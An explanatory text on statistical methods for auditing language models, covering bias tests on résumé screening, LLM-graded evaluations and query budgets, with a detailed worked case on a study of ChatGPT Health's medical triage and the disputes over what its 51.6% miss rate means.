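Data that show "no significant difference" may be compatible with a large difference as well as with none. When Keita and colleagues changed only names and pronouns on eight résumés, GPT-4o-mini gave the male versions $63 more on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −$563 to +$729. In the main study, which included the other cues, the gap was $899 for the regular recruiter and $756 for the senior expert. The small test could have missed an effect nearly that large, so they rightly don't treat it as evidence that names have no effect.

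Gao and colleagues describe four models as having a "null" race gap. One of them, Claude 3 Haiku, had an estimated gap of −0.35 points, almost the same as Gemini-2.5-flash's −0.37, which was significant before the correction. Claude 3 Haiku's interval also includes −0.61, the gap counted as a clear preference for Black names in GPT-4o-mini. Sorting these models into biased and unbiased ones would therefore be a mistake.

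To show that a difference is negligible, the auditor must first decide how large a difference would matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If the limit were half a point in either direction, GPT-5.4-mini would pass, because its interval of −0.48 to +0.21 falls within that limit, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b would not. With a limit of one point, even GPT-4o-mini would pass, despite its statistically significant gap.

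The auditor should set the limit before seeing the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does in its method for detecting changes in a model's behavior. That method also includes two checks that would suit a résumé audit. One compares two sets of answers from the same model to confirm that the test finds no difference. The other makes a change with a known effect to confirm that the test detects it. If an audit can't detect that a model prefers an applicant with ten more years of experience, its failure to detect racial bias is little evidence that the model is unbiased.

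Detecting rare failures requires large samples. If a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases, an auditor needs 299 independent cases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a mistake that happens once in 10,000 cases, the number is about 30,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that finding no failures in 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77. Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 43% chance.

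### When another model does the grading

A yes-or-no answer needs no grading, but a written recommendation does. An auditor with 10,000 of them will probably ask another language model to do it, for example by marking each one as lukewarm or not. That grader makes mistakes, so the auditor also has people grade a sample and measures two things. Sensitivity is the share of truly lukewarm recommendations that the grader marks as lukewarm, and specificity is the share of the others that it correctly leaves unmarked. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these to correct the result. The usual formula is:

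true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 20% of the recommendations are lukewarm, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It will mark 0.9 × 20% + 0.2 × 80% = 34% of them as lukewarm. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.34 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.20.

If the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes for both versions, it will shrink a real difference but won't create a false one. A biased grader can create one. If its specificity is 80% for Emily's recommendations but 70% for Lakisha's, it will mark 34% of Emily's and 42% of Lakisha's as lukewarm even if the true rate is 20% for both. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of the same problem when researchers use one set of human-graded answers to correct the scores of several models, and that corrections based on small sets can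 be unstable.

The auditor should have people grade enough recommendations from each version to measure the grader's errors for each version separately. Removing names and pronouns before grading also helps, although other wording may still reveal which version the grader is reading.

Simple word counts have a similar problem. Keita and colleagues put warmer words into the female versions of the résumés, and the models often repeated them in their recommendations. The models used more words related to warmth for the female versions, but this difference disappeared or shrank for most models when the researchers removed the inserted words from both recommendations in each pair. They tested the procedure by replacing each female recommendation with a copy of the matching male one and confirming that the measured difference was exactly zero.

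### Getting by with fewer queries

If new scenarios were free, the best use of a fixed number of queries would be to run each version of each scenario once. In practice somebody has to write and check the scenarios. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the best number of runs when new cases cost money. For the worked example it becomes:

best number of runs = √((0.5 / 0.04) × (cost of a new scenario / cost of one pair of answers))

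The 0.5 is the variance of the difference between two single answers, and the 0.04 is the variance of the effect between scenarios. If a new scenario costs the same as a pair of answers, three or four runs per scenario are best. If it costs 32 times as much, 20 runs are best, so the auditor's original plan might have been sensible.

Repetition usually helps less than in this example, where every answer was close to a coin flip. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each. On average, a model passed or failed all five attempts on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23%. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs in a pilot study to measure the randomness and spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

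When an auditor runs out of cases, new prompt wordings may be a better use of money than more repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found this on a test of academic knowledge, where about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between tasks and repeats, and use disagreements between repeats to calculate narrower confidence intervals. With 1,100 answers per model on a programming test, their intervals were typically 30.6% narrower than those from random sampling.

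A more ambitious method chooses each query in light of the previous answers. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, wanted to know how much better a system ranks texts about one group than texts about another. For a hate-speech detector, ranking well means giving hateful comments higher scores than harmless ones. Their method begins with a large pool of texts that people have already labeled, and works as follows:

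1. The auditor sends a small, balanced sample of the texts to the service and records the scores.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to approximate those scores. One makes the gap between the groups as large as the known scores allow, and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two.
3. The auditor finds the texts on which the two small models disagree most, and sends those to the service.
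4. The auditor retrains both models with the new scores and repeats the process until the two estimates of the gap are close together.

Hartmann and colleagues first tried this on a hate-speech detector that they had deliberately biased. They needed 144 queries to estimate the gap to within 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is random ranking and 1 is perfect, compared with 5,956 for an ordinary sample balanced between the groups. The reduction was smaller when they asked GPT-4.1-mini to guess people's occupations from their biographies, from 1,748 queries to 340. For a rougher estimate of that gap, to within 0.05, the number of queries fell from 212 to 148.

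The method needs a labeled pool of texts, about 50,000 in each of these tests, and a service that returns scores, not just words. It replaces the cost of queries with the cost of repeatedly training models, which may be a poor trade for a small organization. The interval between the two estimates isn't guaranteed to contain the true gap, and it contained the gap less often for GPT-4.1-mini than for the hate-speech detector.

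It also measures a gap between groups without showing what causes it. An auditor could use it to check cheaply whether a screening tool ranks women's biographies less accurately than men's, but would still need matched pairs to find out whether the name caused the difference.

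## A worked case: testing ChatGPT Health on medical emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT built for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), published in February, reported that ChatGPT Health had rated emergencies as less urgent than they were in 33 of 64 answers, or 51.6%. News outlets repeated the figure, OpenAI called the study misleading, and a second team argued that much of the failure came from how the Mount Sinai team had asked its questions. The Mount Sinai team released its prompts and the answers, and the journal published the reviewers' reports, so anyone can check what the 51.6% consists of.

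### From 30 scenarios to 960 answers

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. To test it, the team wrote 30 scenarios, ranging from a sore throat to a suspected blood clot, across 21 areas of medicine. Each scenario had two versions. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added test results, vital signs and examination findings. This made 60 short written cases, called vignettes.

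Each vignette had 16 variants, which combined four features in a factorial design: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether the patient repeated someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as poor insurance. The team entered all 960 messages on the ChatGPT Health website between 9 and 11 January, each in a new chat. They entered each message only once, so they couldn't measure how often the service gave different answers to the same message.

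The messages were in the first person but looked like a form, with headings for symptoms and history. They included instructions for the chatbot to use only the information given, explain its answer in up to 150 words, choose one of four letters and state its confidence. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question. According to the study's supplement, even the template without test results began with a question about what "these results" might mean.

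Three doctors on the team had used clinical guidelines to choose the correct letters. They accepted only one letter for the half of the vignettes that the study calls clear cases, and either of two neighboring letters for the borderline half. The table shows the clear cases.

| Correct answer | Answers | Right | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
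| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health never sent patients to the emergency department when they could have stayed at home. When it made a mistake with these patients, it usually recommended an ordinary appointment.

### Friends, race and the crisis banner

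The clearest experimental result was the effect of other people's opinions, such as a friend saying that "it's nothing serious". In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health's answer differed from its baseline 32 times out of 240 with such a remark and 8 times out of 240 without one. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). This ratio is much larger than the fourfold difference in the raw rates because it estimates the effect within a single vignette, and the answers to most vignettes rarely changed.

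The study's abstract attributes this to family or friends playing down symptoms, but some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changed answers moved toward less urgent care. Of the 32 that changed with a remark present, 30 were still at a level the doctors accepted. In the clear cases that needed at least a doctor within two days, the service rated 15 of 112 too low with a remark and 20 of 112 without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment shows that a friend's opinion can change advice in borderline cases, but not that reassurance from friends made ChatGPT Health miss emergencies.

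Race and sex had no significant effect. In the same clear cases, the service rated urgency too low for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The data are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients. The team named race only for Black patients, so the test compared patients described as Black with patients whose race was not mentioned.

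The net difference of three answers comes entirely from one vignette, diabetic ketoacidosis with test results, in which the service rated four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients too low. Spreading five mistakes at random over those 16 patients would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The result is weak evidence of bias, but it doesn't support the paper's statement that the service showed "resistance to sociodemographic biases" either.

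The team also recorded when the website displayed a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. For a 27-year-old who described suicidal thoughts and had considered a method, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms, but in none when it also listed normal test results. A reviewer asked for more cases, so the team added five scenarios. This made seven scenarios with two versions each, and the banner appeared for 4 of the 14 vignettes.

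The paper calls this pattern inverted, meaning that the banner appeared more reliably for patients at lower risk, and Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), repeated the claim. The banner appeared with 16 of 96 answers for patients who had considered a method and 23 of 96 for patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 16 came from one scenario and all 23 from another, so the comparison is between two invented patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote in their letter to the reviewers that they had found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. The evidence that the banner was erratic is strong, and an API test would have missed it because the banner is part of the website, not the model's reply.

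### Sixty-four answers about two illnesses

The 64 emergency answers came from four vignettes about two patients. One was a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The other was a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The team later tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

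| Emergency | Version | Rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | With test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | Both | 0 of 128 |

The 51.6% is therefore the average of 87.5% for asthma and 15.6% for diabetic ketoacidosis, with each illness counting equally, and it describes neither illness well. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot didn't send patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to the hospital, but it had done so in 27 of 32 answers.

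Pooling all six illnesses gives 33 of 192, or 17%, but that isn't the true rate of missed emergencies either. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four cases, chosen because they were unmistakable. The team tested these on 27 January, when OpenAI may have been running a different version. Adding four more textbook cases with the same result would have lowered the rate to 10% without any change in the service.

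The miss rate also depends on what counts as an emergency. For 384 answers about borderline cases, the doctors accepted either a visit within two days or the emergency department. ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option in 72.7% of them, and none of these counted as mistakes. Someone who thought all those patients belonged in the emergency department could add the 384 answers to the 192 and again get a miss rate of over half.

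These percentages are averages over hand-picked cases, not a sample of the emergencies that people bring to ChatGPT Health, so they don't estimate how often it misses those emergencies. A confidence interval can't fix this. The interval around 51.6% would run from about 39% to 64% if the 64 answers were independent, but repeats of a case don't count as new cases, as in the standard-error example in the previous section. And with only two illnesses, whose rates were 88% and 16%, we can infer almost nothing about the average for other illnesses.

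In the published *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's reviewers likewise pointed out that the variants hardly affected the answers, so the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times". The 16 variants help in studying the effect of friends' remarks but add little to a study of emergencies. For that, the team needed more illnesses.

The difference between the asthma case and the textbook cases may still hint at which emergencies the service misses. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that the chatbot had trouble when there was an "element of time". Its asthma answers identified carbon dioxide building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but then described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service recognizes emergencies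 that are already obvious and misses ones that are still developing. Two developing emergencies are too few to establish this, especially since the service got most of the answers right for one of them, diabetic ketoacidosis.

### What the reviewers doubted

The reviewers mainly questioned how realistic the test was. One wrote that real users send wordy, disorganized messages and that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled those messages. The same reviewer added that people in a true emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Another thought that the prompts didn't represent what a patient would type, and that a chatbot might answer differently in its own words than when forced to pick a letter. This reviewer suggested letting it answer freely and sorting the answers into the four levels afterwards. The journal's editors asked for any available data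 on actual use.

Ramaswamy and colleagues had no such data. They replied that they had standardized the messages to isolate the features of interest "at the cost of ecological validity", and acknowledged that they had tried only one template. They added the forced letter to the paper's limitations and called the study a stress test.

Their defense works for the experiment on friends' remarks, which compares the same patient with and without a remark, so the effects of a fixed format cancel out. It works less well for the 51.6% failure rate, which isn't a difference between two versions of a message. The realism of the message and the form of the answer directly affect that rate.

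### Would real use be worse?

The team also defended the headline figure by arguing that if ChatGPT Health misses half of emergencies when it gets clear and complete information, it will probably do no better with real patients' muddled messages. In their reply to the reviewers, they called the measured error rate a likely "lower bound" in one passage, but said in another that only a test on natural messages could show whether such messages would raise or lower the rate. The published paper calls the study a conservative test and says that performance with incomplete information is "unlikely to be superior".

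The argument has some support. Patients do leave things out, and the paper cites a randomized study in which people using chatbots for medical advice underreported symptoms. But it depends on more complete information leading to safer answers, and the emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test don't support that. Adding test results raised the share rated too low from 46.9% to 56.2%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. All five mistakes on diabetic ketoacidosis came when the chatbot had the laboratory values, some of which it called reassuring. With only the symptoms, it sent the patient to the emergency department every time.

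The assumption is much better supported for patients who could have stayed at home. When ChatGPT Health had no test results for these patients, it rated their cases as too urgent in 95.3% of its answers, compared with 34.4% when it had results. Most people asking about a sore throat have no laboratory report, so advice to make unnecessary appointments might well be more common in real use than in the study as a whole.

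The study also didn't let the chatbot ask questions, as it can in real conversations, where a patient who omits a symptom at first may mention it when asked. Real emergencies might also include more strokes and fewer ambiguous asthma attacks, or the reverse. Nobody can estimate the combined effect of these differences without data, so 51.6% is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the failure rate in real use.

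### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI made a similar objection more bluntly. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a recommendation from a single message. It also told Pulse Today that it welcomed independent research and continually updated the model.

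The point about conversations is fair, but a test can be unrealistic without the product being safer than the test suggests. A patient may well send one message, read "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and close the app. OpenAI runs the service, so it is much better placed than a hospital research team to find out how emergency conversations usually go.

OpenAI had also said that ChatGPT Health wasn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. That is a weak objection to a triage test, because the company's launch announcement said the product could help decide how urgently to encourage people to see a clinician.

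Mount Sinai and OpenAI gave different impressions of how many people were at risk. Mount Sinai said in its announcement that about 40 million people a day were using the tool. According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, OpenAI said availability was still limited. Multiplying 40 million by 51.6%, or by any other rate from the study, would be meaningless because it would treat every user as an emergency patient.

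### Changing only the answer format

Four researchers in Australia tested the objection about format. ChatGPT Health wasn't available there, so they sent questions to other models through APIs. Their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), reports two studies with opposing overall results.

For the earlier study, the researchers wrote 17 scenarios of their own with the help of language models. Five models were correct 63.6% of the time under exam-style rules like those in the original prompt, and 70.1% of the time when they could answer a patient-style message freely. The most striking result came from one asthma case, which the researchers ran 25 times per model in each format. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25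 when it could write freely. Gemini 3 Flash's count rose from 6 to 25, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were correct in all 25 runs in both formats.

An early version of the paper reported only this study, and its bolder title attributed the failure to format, "not model capability". But the comparison between exam-style and natural messages changed several things at once, including the models' hidden instructions and, in some messages, the amount of information. The team also used its own cases. Its patient with diabetic ketoacidosis had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting, a far more obvious emergency than the original patient's thirst and mild nausea.

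In the later study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six models in four formats. They used the original 60 vignettes, each in the variant with a white male patient, no remark from a friend and no obstacle to care. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might put it, with the aim of neither adding nor removing facts. A doctor checked every rewrite, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency.

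| Message | Form of the answer | All 60 vignettes rated correctly | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original prompt without the answer rules | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style rewrite | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style rewrite | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

This time free-text answers did slightly worse than the original prompt, and single-letter answers did best. Fraile Navarro and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different cases, to the earlier study changing several things at once, and above all to the grading that only free-text answers need. They no longer claim that natural conversation fixes the models' failures.

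The 17% in the first row means that six other models rated the same four emergency vignettes too low in 8 of 48 answers. All eight mistakes were on the asthma case without test results. This figure is unrelated to the 17% from pooling six illnesses.

These percentages share the weakness of the original headline, because they also come from four vignettes about two illnesses. The plain variants may also make the other models look safer. In a separate check on the symptoms-only emergencies, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the diabetic ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department in all eight variants that left out another person's opinion, but in only one of the eight that included it. So a friend's remark can change the advice in a clear emergency, at least for that model.

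The plain variants also happen to make ChatGPT Health look better. It rated only one of the four emergencies too low in these variants, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues call this 25% the right figure to compare with theirs. But one of the three it got right was the symptoms-only asthma case, which it got wrong in all 15 other variants, so the 25% is a poor indication of how the service usually handled that patient.

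### When "be seen today" counts as a miss

Most of the free-text answers that counted as mistakes still conveyed some urgency. For the diabetic patient without test results, the models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or couldn't be taken.

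The four-letter scale has no letter for same-day advice, which falls between C (a doctor within 24–48 hours) and D (the emergency department now). Two language models graded the free-text answers, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions attached to it. They therefore usually gave same-day advice a C, which counted as a miss. Every free-text emergency answer that did not get a D got a C.

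The graders didn't always agree, even on identical text. When the six models answered the original question about this patient without the answer rules, one grader counted one answer that recommended the emergency department, and the other counted five. The choice of grader alone changed the failure rate for that vignette from 83% to 17%.

Whether the advice was safe is a medical question. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that even mild diabetic ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency. If so, telling patients to seek emergency care only if a home glucose reading is high could lose valuable time. One doctor who checked a sample for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought same-day advice was appropriate and safe for the symptoms-only cases, but that opinion was based on only two answers about those vignettes. However, a patient with known diabetes probably owns a glucose meter, and the original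 vignettes didn't include a reading from one.

About 60% of the free-text answers made going to the emergency department depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question. In an app, the patient could reply and the advice could change. The researchers graded the model's first answer as if the conversation had ended there, and they consider this the most serious limitation of their free-text test.

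They also explain that they can't fully separate two possible causes of the differences between formats. The models wrote new answers for each format, so the advice itself may have changed, or the scoring may have treated similar advice differently. In one passage, they write that "identical advice" scored as D when the model answered with a letter, but the design can't show that the advice was identical. Grading one set of saved answers on two scales, one with a level for "today" and one without, would isolate the effect of the scoring.

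### Poor knowledge or too little caution?

A model can recognize that a patient may be in danger and still advise waiting, if it treats an unnecessary hospital trip as a serious mistake. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this explained the missed emergencies. They studied GPT-5-mini, which ChatGPT Health reportedly used, and several other models.

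The researchers asked each model how likely it was that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate chat, what the patient should do. If missing an emergency is *r* times as bad as sending someone to the hospital unnecessarily, the model should recommend the emergency department whenever

probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + *r*)

With *r* = 10, a probability above 1 in 11 is enough, but with *r* = 1/10, it has to exceed 10 in 11. The researchers could estimate the *r* a model seemed to be using by comparing its probabilities with its advice.

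The models were good at ranking patients by risk. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they assigned the emergency a higher probability at least 95% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times worse than an unnecessary referral, it sent roughly 50% more of the true emergencies to the emergency department without sending more of the other patients. A lack of caution therefore seems to explain much of the problem, and a company could make the model more cautious by adding a sentence to its hidden instructions.

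ChatGPT Health's threshold for referral doesn't explain all the emergencies it missed, because it caught fewer than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of unnecessary referrals. The main analysis also used the same 64 emergency messages, so the high ranking scores mostly reflect the models' ability to tell asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis apart from milder complaints. When Yamin and colleagues added the textbook and borderline cases and counted them all as emergencies, the scores were still between 88% and 94%.

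### What is left of the finding

The asthma case with test results is the strongest evidence against ChatGPT Health. The service told this patient to see a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of 16 variants, including the plain one. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues sent the plain version to six other models, word for word and with the same four letters, all 12 answers recommended going to the emergency department. Since the other models answered correctly in the same exam-style format, the format can't be the whole explanation. The model, OpenAI's hidden instructions or both could account for the difference. The diabetic ketoacidosis case with test results supports the same conclusion, since ChatGPT Health got it wrong in 5 of 16 variants while the other models got it right every time.

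The finding still depends on the original doctors' view that the asthma patient needed emergency care. All three agreed on this, based on asthma guidelines, but the doctor who audited the later study disagreed. If that doctor is right, 28 of the 33 cases counted as missed emergencies weren't emergencies. The doubt is more serious for the symptoms-only version, because the other models also mostly chose C and the patient's message contained none of the measurements that made the other version alarming.

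The data don't support the broader claim that ChatGPT Health misses more than half of medical emergencies. In the test, it repeatedly underestimated one dangerous asthma attack, sometimes underestimated diabetic ketoacidosis, and recognized four textbook emergencies every time. The underestimates are still a good reason to investigate the product, because people may consult it when they are struggling to breathe.

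The test can no longer be repeated on the same service. Yamin and colleagues report that the January version is not publicly accessible. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reported that in July OpenAI announced a new space for medical records called Health in ChatGPT. Ramaswamy and colleagues never let the January service answer the asthma patient in its own words or ask a question first, and neither can be tested now.

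## What a controlled result says about real use

Much of the dispute over ChatGPT Health came from people reading a test on 60 invented cases as an estimate of how often the service fails real users. Of the several kinds of claim a controlled test can support, a failure rate in real use is the hardest to establish.

### Four claims

Suppose an auditor sends the same invented medical questions to two chatbots, A and B. The results might lead to any of these claims.

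| Claim | Example | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can happen | "A told a stroke patient to wait until Monday." | One saved answer from the service |
| This feature causes a difference in these cases | "Mentioning a friend's reassurance made A's advice less urgent." | Matched pairs, with enough separate cases to rule out chance |
| One service does better than the other | "A missed fewer of these emergencies than B." | The same inputs and scoring for both services |
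| The failure happens at this rate among users | "A gives dangerous advice in 3% of its medical conversations." | Failure rates for each kind of question, and how often users ask each kind |

Only the last claim requires the auditor to know what users send. The second and third can be true of the tested cases even if they fail in other cases, but few readers care about the tested cases for their own sake. An employer choosing between two screening tools wants to know which will be fairer to its own applicants. To answer that, the auditor needs evidence that the result holds when the inputs change.

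### From failure rates to a real-world rate

If an auditor knows how often the service fails on each kind of input, and how common each kind is, the overall rate is a weighted sum:

real-world failure rate = sum over all kinds of input of (share of use × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in 50% of emergencies and 2% of other conversations.

| Emergencies as a share of use | Calculation | Overall failure rate |
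|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 2% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 2% | 6.8% |

The chatbot is the same in both rows. An auditor who tested it on 100 emergencies and 100 other questions would report an average of 26%, which depends on the questions the auditor chose.

An auditor can have good reasons to write such a list. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a paper on building test sets, says that a set should resemble real use but also contain enough high-risk prompts to give meaningful results. Those two aims conflict when the dangerous cases are rare. The auditor can oversample them safely by reporting a separate rate for each kind of question. Anyone who later learns how common each kind is in real use can then work out the overall rate, though a hospital may care more about the 50% than about the overall rate.

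Which service is better can also depend on the shares. Suppose a second chatbot fails in 20% of emergencies and 4% of other conversations. If emergencies are 1% of use, its overall rate is 4.2%, which is worse than the first chatbot's 2.5%. If they are 10% of use, its rate is 5.6%, which is better than the first chatbot's 6.8%. The two rates are equal when emergencies make up 6.25% of use. An auditor who doesn't know the shares can call one service safer overall only if it does at least as well on every kind of conversation.

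The formula is also reliable only if the tested emergencies are typical of those users describe. If the auditor got the 50% from a few hand-picked cases, the total may be wrong even if the shares are accurate.

### When some kinds of use are untested

An auditor will rarely have tested everything people use a service for. Suppose the tested kinds cover 80% of use and fail at an average rate of *r*, weighted by how common they are. The other 20% might never fail or always fail, so the total lies between these bounds:

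0.8*r* ≤ real-world failure rate ≤ 0.8*r* + 0.2

If *r* is 3%, the real-world rate is between 2.4% and 22.4%. More queries of the kinds already tested will make *r* more precise, but the range will still be at least 20 percentage points wide. Testing a new kind of question that makes up 5% of use would narrow the range by 5 points.

The auditor can also narrow the range by assuming, for example, that the untested kinds fail at most 10% of the time. The upper bound then falls to 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% = 4.4%. The assumption may be reasonable, but the auditor should publish the range with and without it so that readers can see how much it narrows the result. Outside auditors usually also have to estimate the 80%, the share of real use that the tested kinds cover.

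### Short tests and realistic tasks

Researchers can check whether a result carries over to real use by testing the same models with both artificial and more realistic tests. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) did this for stereotypes about gender and occupation in *Bias in Language Models*. In one of their short tests, the model had to identify whom "he" or "she" referred to in a sentence about two people, such as a physician and a secretary. Another measured whether the model was more likely to continue a phrase such as "accountant is" with a male or a female word.

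For the realistic tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a profile of an imaginary customer with that job, and a simple paragraph for an English learner about someone with that job. Lum and colleagues then scored the short tests and the longer texts with the same three measures of bias.

Of the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on all three measures in the short tests. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and measure, while a size picked at random would be the least biased in about three. The results for Google's Flan-PaLM models were similar.

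These seven models are now obsolete, and the study covered only one kind of bias. The realistic tasks also gave conflicting results, so a test with bedtime stories would have predicted bias in customer profiles poorly. Lum and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the realistic prompts themselves, without systematically studying how people phrase such requests.

### Adding the details of a real employer

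Hiring tests give more direct evidence about matched pairs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, began with the usual matched résumés and told the models in every prompt not to discriminate. In this simple setting, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points.

Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the details for Meta, the gap for Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap in any of the experiments was 12 points. Whenever the added details produced a gap, it favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

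Meta's description praises diversity, which might have explained the direction. But when the researchers removed those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same.

The effect of one detail also depended on the others. When the leading models had to reason step by step before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, possibly because a strict limit makes more applicants borderline cases, where a name can tip the decision. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that limit, so the researchers used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that part.

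An auditor who ran only the simple test would have correctly found that changing the name had little effect on those prompts, but would have been wrong to tell Meta that its own screening would be fair. The realistic version was still a controlled experiment, because the prompts for both applicants in a pair included the same company description. Auditors can therefore make the setting more realistic and still use matched pairs by including the company description as another feature in a factorial design.

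The prompts still didn't closely match a real hiring process. Most had no job description, and one of the two sets of applicants came entirely from information technology. The direction of the bias also isn't the same for every hiring task, since Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for the male versions of their résumés.

### Does the ranking carry over?

Recent comparisons give little support to claims that one service is fairer than another. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, rebuilt ten bias tests and ran them all on ten leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. Eight of the tests detected bias related to gender and occupation. On the other two, the models nearly always gave neutral answers.

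The eight tests didn't agree on which models were most biased. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when every test ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. *W* was 0.07, below the 0.12 that random rankings would average.

One explanation is that the models were too similar to rank. To check, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models. Several tests then ranked the models more consistently across the two halves of their questions, but the tests still didn't agree with each other. The researchers think the tests measure different things. The bias also changed direction between tests, which supports this. The models mostly favored women when they had to choose between two equal applicants, but followed male stereotypes when they invented characters freely. In a version about social class, the models picked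 the working-class applicant in 273 of 278 decisions, yet their free descriptions leaned slightly toward class stereotypes.

The study is too small to rule out weak agreement. Each test had only 12 to 40 questions. Guey and colleagues estimate that the test with invented characters, which had 40, would need about 248 to rank such similar models reliably.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular benchmark for social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A buyer who picks the model with the best BBQ accuracy may therefore get the one that reasons best rather than the least biased one.

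Some rankings do carry over to real data. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compared how well four systems found debris on roads in real and synthetic drone images. All four scored lower on the synthetic images, but their order was the same. Gemini's lead was clear on both sets, while the order of the other three could have been due to chance. The synthetic images would therefore have been enough to choose the best system, but not to estimate how much debris it would miss.

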